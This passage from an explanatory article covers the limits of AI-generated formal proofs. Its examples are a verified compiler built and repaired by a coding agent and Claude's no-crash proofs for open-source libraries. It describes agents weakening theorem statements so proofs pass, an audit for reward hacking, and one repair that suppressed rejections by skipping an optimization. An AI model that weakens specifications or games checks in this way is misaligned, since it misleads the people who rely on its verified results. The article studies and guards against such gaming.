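theorem free_from_50 (total : Nat) (h : total ≥ 50) :
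    shippingFee total = 0
```

The theorem covers every order of 50 euros or more but no smaller ones, so a function that returns 0 for every order also satisfies it. A second theorem, that orders under 50 euros cost 5 euros to ship, would rule that function out.

Both theorems would still hold for `total > 49`, because `Nat` means a whole number and no whole number lies between 49 and 50. If an order in the real shop totals 49.50, the customer gets free shipping by mistake even though the proof is valid. Counting in cents would fix this, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

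Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The statement being proved is easier to get wrong, or to cheat on. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three checks: whether the proof checker accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification matches what the user meant. A condition defined as always true passes the first two.

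An assumption can also be too narrow. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote that a number *k* must be smaller than the count of distinct values in a list, although *k* may also equal it. A proof built on that assumption would not cover the case where the two are equal, and the program could fail there.

If an agent writes both the theorem statement and the proof, it can make the proof easier by weakening the statement. *Updates* (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and checking the finished proofs against them. Restoring the official test files serves the same purpose for tests.

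### A compiler that agents wrote, proved and repaired

Martin Rinard, who took part in the 2015 recheck of GenProg's patches, supervised a coding agent that built a compiler called Axon. The agent also proved in Lean that compiled programs behave like their source code. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, July 2026) tests the parts that the proof assumes are correct. These include the parser, which reads the source text; the printer, which writes out the machine instructions; and a model of how the processor executes them.

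Of 8,200 random instruction sequences, 82% exposed a defect. In one case, the processor model compared decimal numbers as if they were whole numbers, which reversed the order of negative ones. The proof was valid for the modeled processor, but a program that compared −2.5 with −1.5 could behave incorrectly on a real one. The parser failed on all 13.8 million programs in its first test, apparently because nobody had tried it on the output of the compiler's own source-code printer.

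Each of Axon's optimizations produces a certificate that its change is safe, and a checker proven correct discards the optimization if the certificate is inadequate. Testing with random programs led to 14 repairs in this part of the compiler. One fixed an optimization that could overwrite a value the program still needed. The checker had been correctly rejecting that optimization. Eight others made the checker accept valid certificates it had been rejecting. Loosening a check can let errors through, but here the agent also had to update the proof that the checker accepts only safe changes.

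The agent made 23 repairs, which cost between $0.85 and $43.54 each and about $171 in total, not counting failed attempts. The most expensive repairs required changes to proofs.

Rinard also looked for signs of reward hacking, since the agent had developed Axon against a small set of benchmark programs and might have fitted the compiler to them. The initial failure rates were high, as such fitting could produce, but a few small repairs made thousands of new random programs work, which suggests isolated mistakes. Rinard read every repair and found no hacking. One repair does recall GenProg, in that the agent stopped some rejections by having the compiler skip a correct optimization whose certificate was wrong. This did no harm, because the checker had already been discarding the optimization. Rinard was testing a compiler from the same project, but the code and repair transcripts are public,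 so anyone can check the conclusion.

### 123 libraries and one narrow guarantee

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds libraries unusual inputs to make them crash. Anthropic and the company Theorem turned these crash tests into statements about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests, for inputs under 64 MB. They show that the program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux.

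This is a much stronger result than passing the same crash tests, and the work exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of them, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. But a library that returns the wrong answer still meets the specification unless one of the assertions checks that answer. A proof of this kind would catch the web shop's misspelled `totl`, which crashes, but miss a bug that gives every order free shipping.

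The proofs total 180 million lines, more than people could have written, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's figures work out at about 33 lines of proof for each machine instruction. Even the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

Writing specifications hasn't become easier to the same degree as writing proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but Anthropic's project fits their argument. "Doesn't crash" means the same for every library, so the team could generate its specifications from existing tests. Claude also proved something about correct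 behaviour, that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that format. Few programs have such a standard, and a specification for the web shop would have to be based on a customer's complaint alone.
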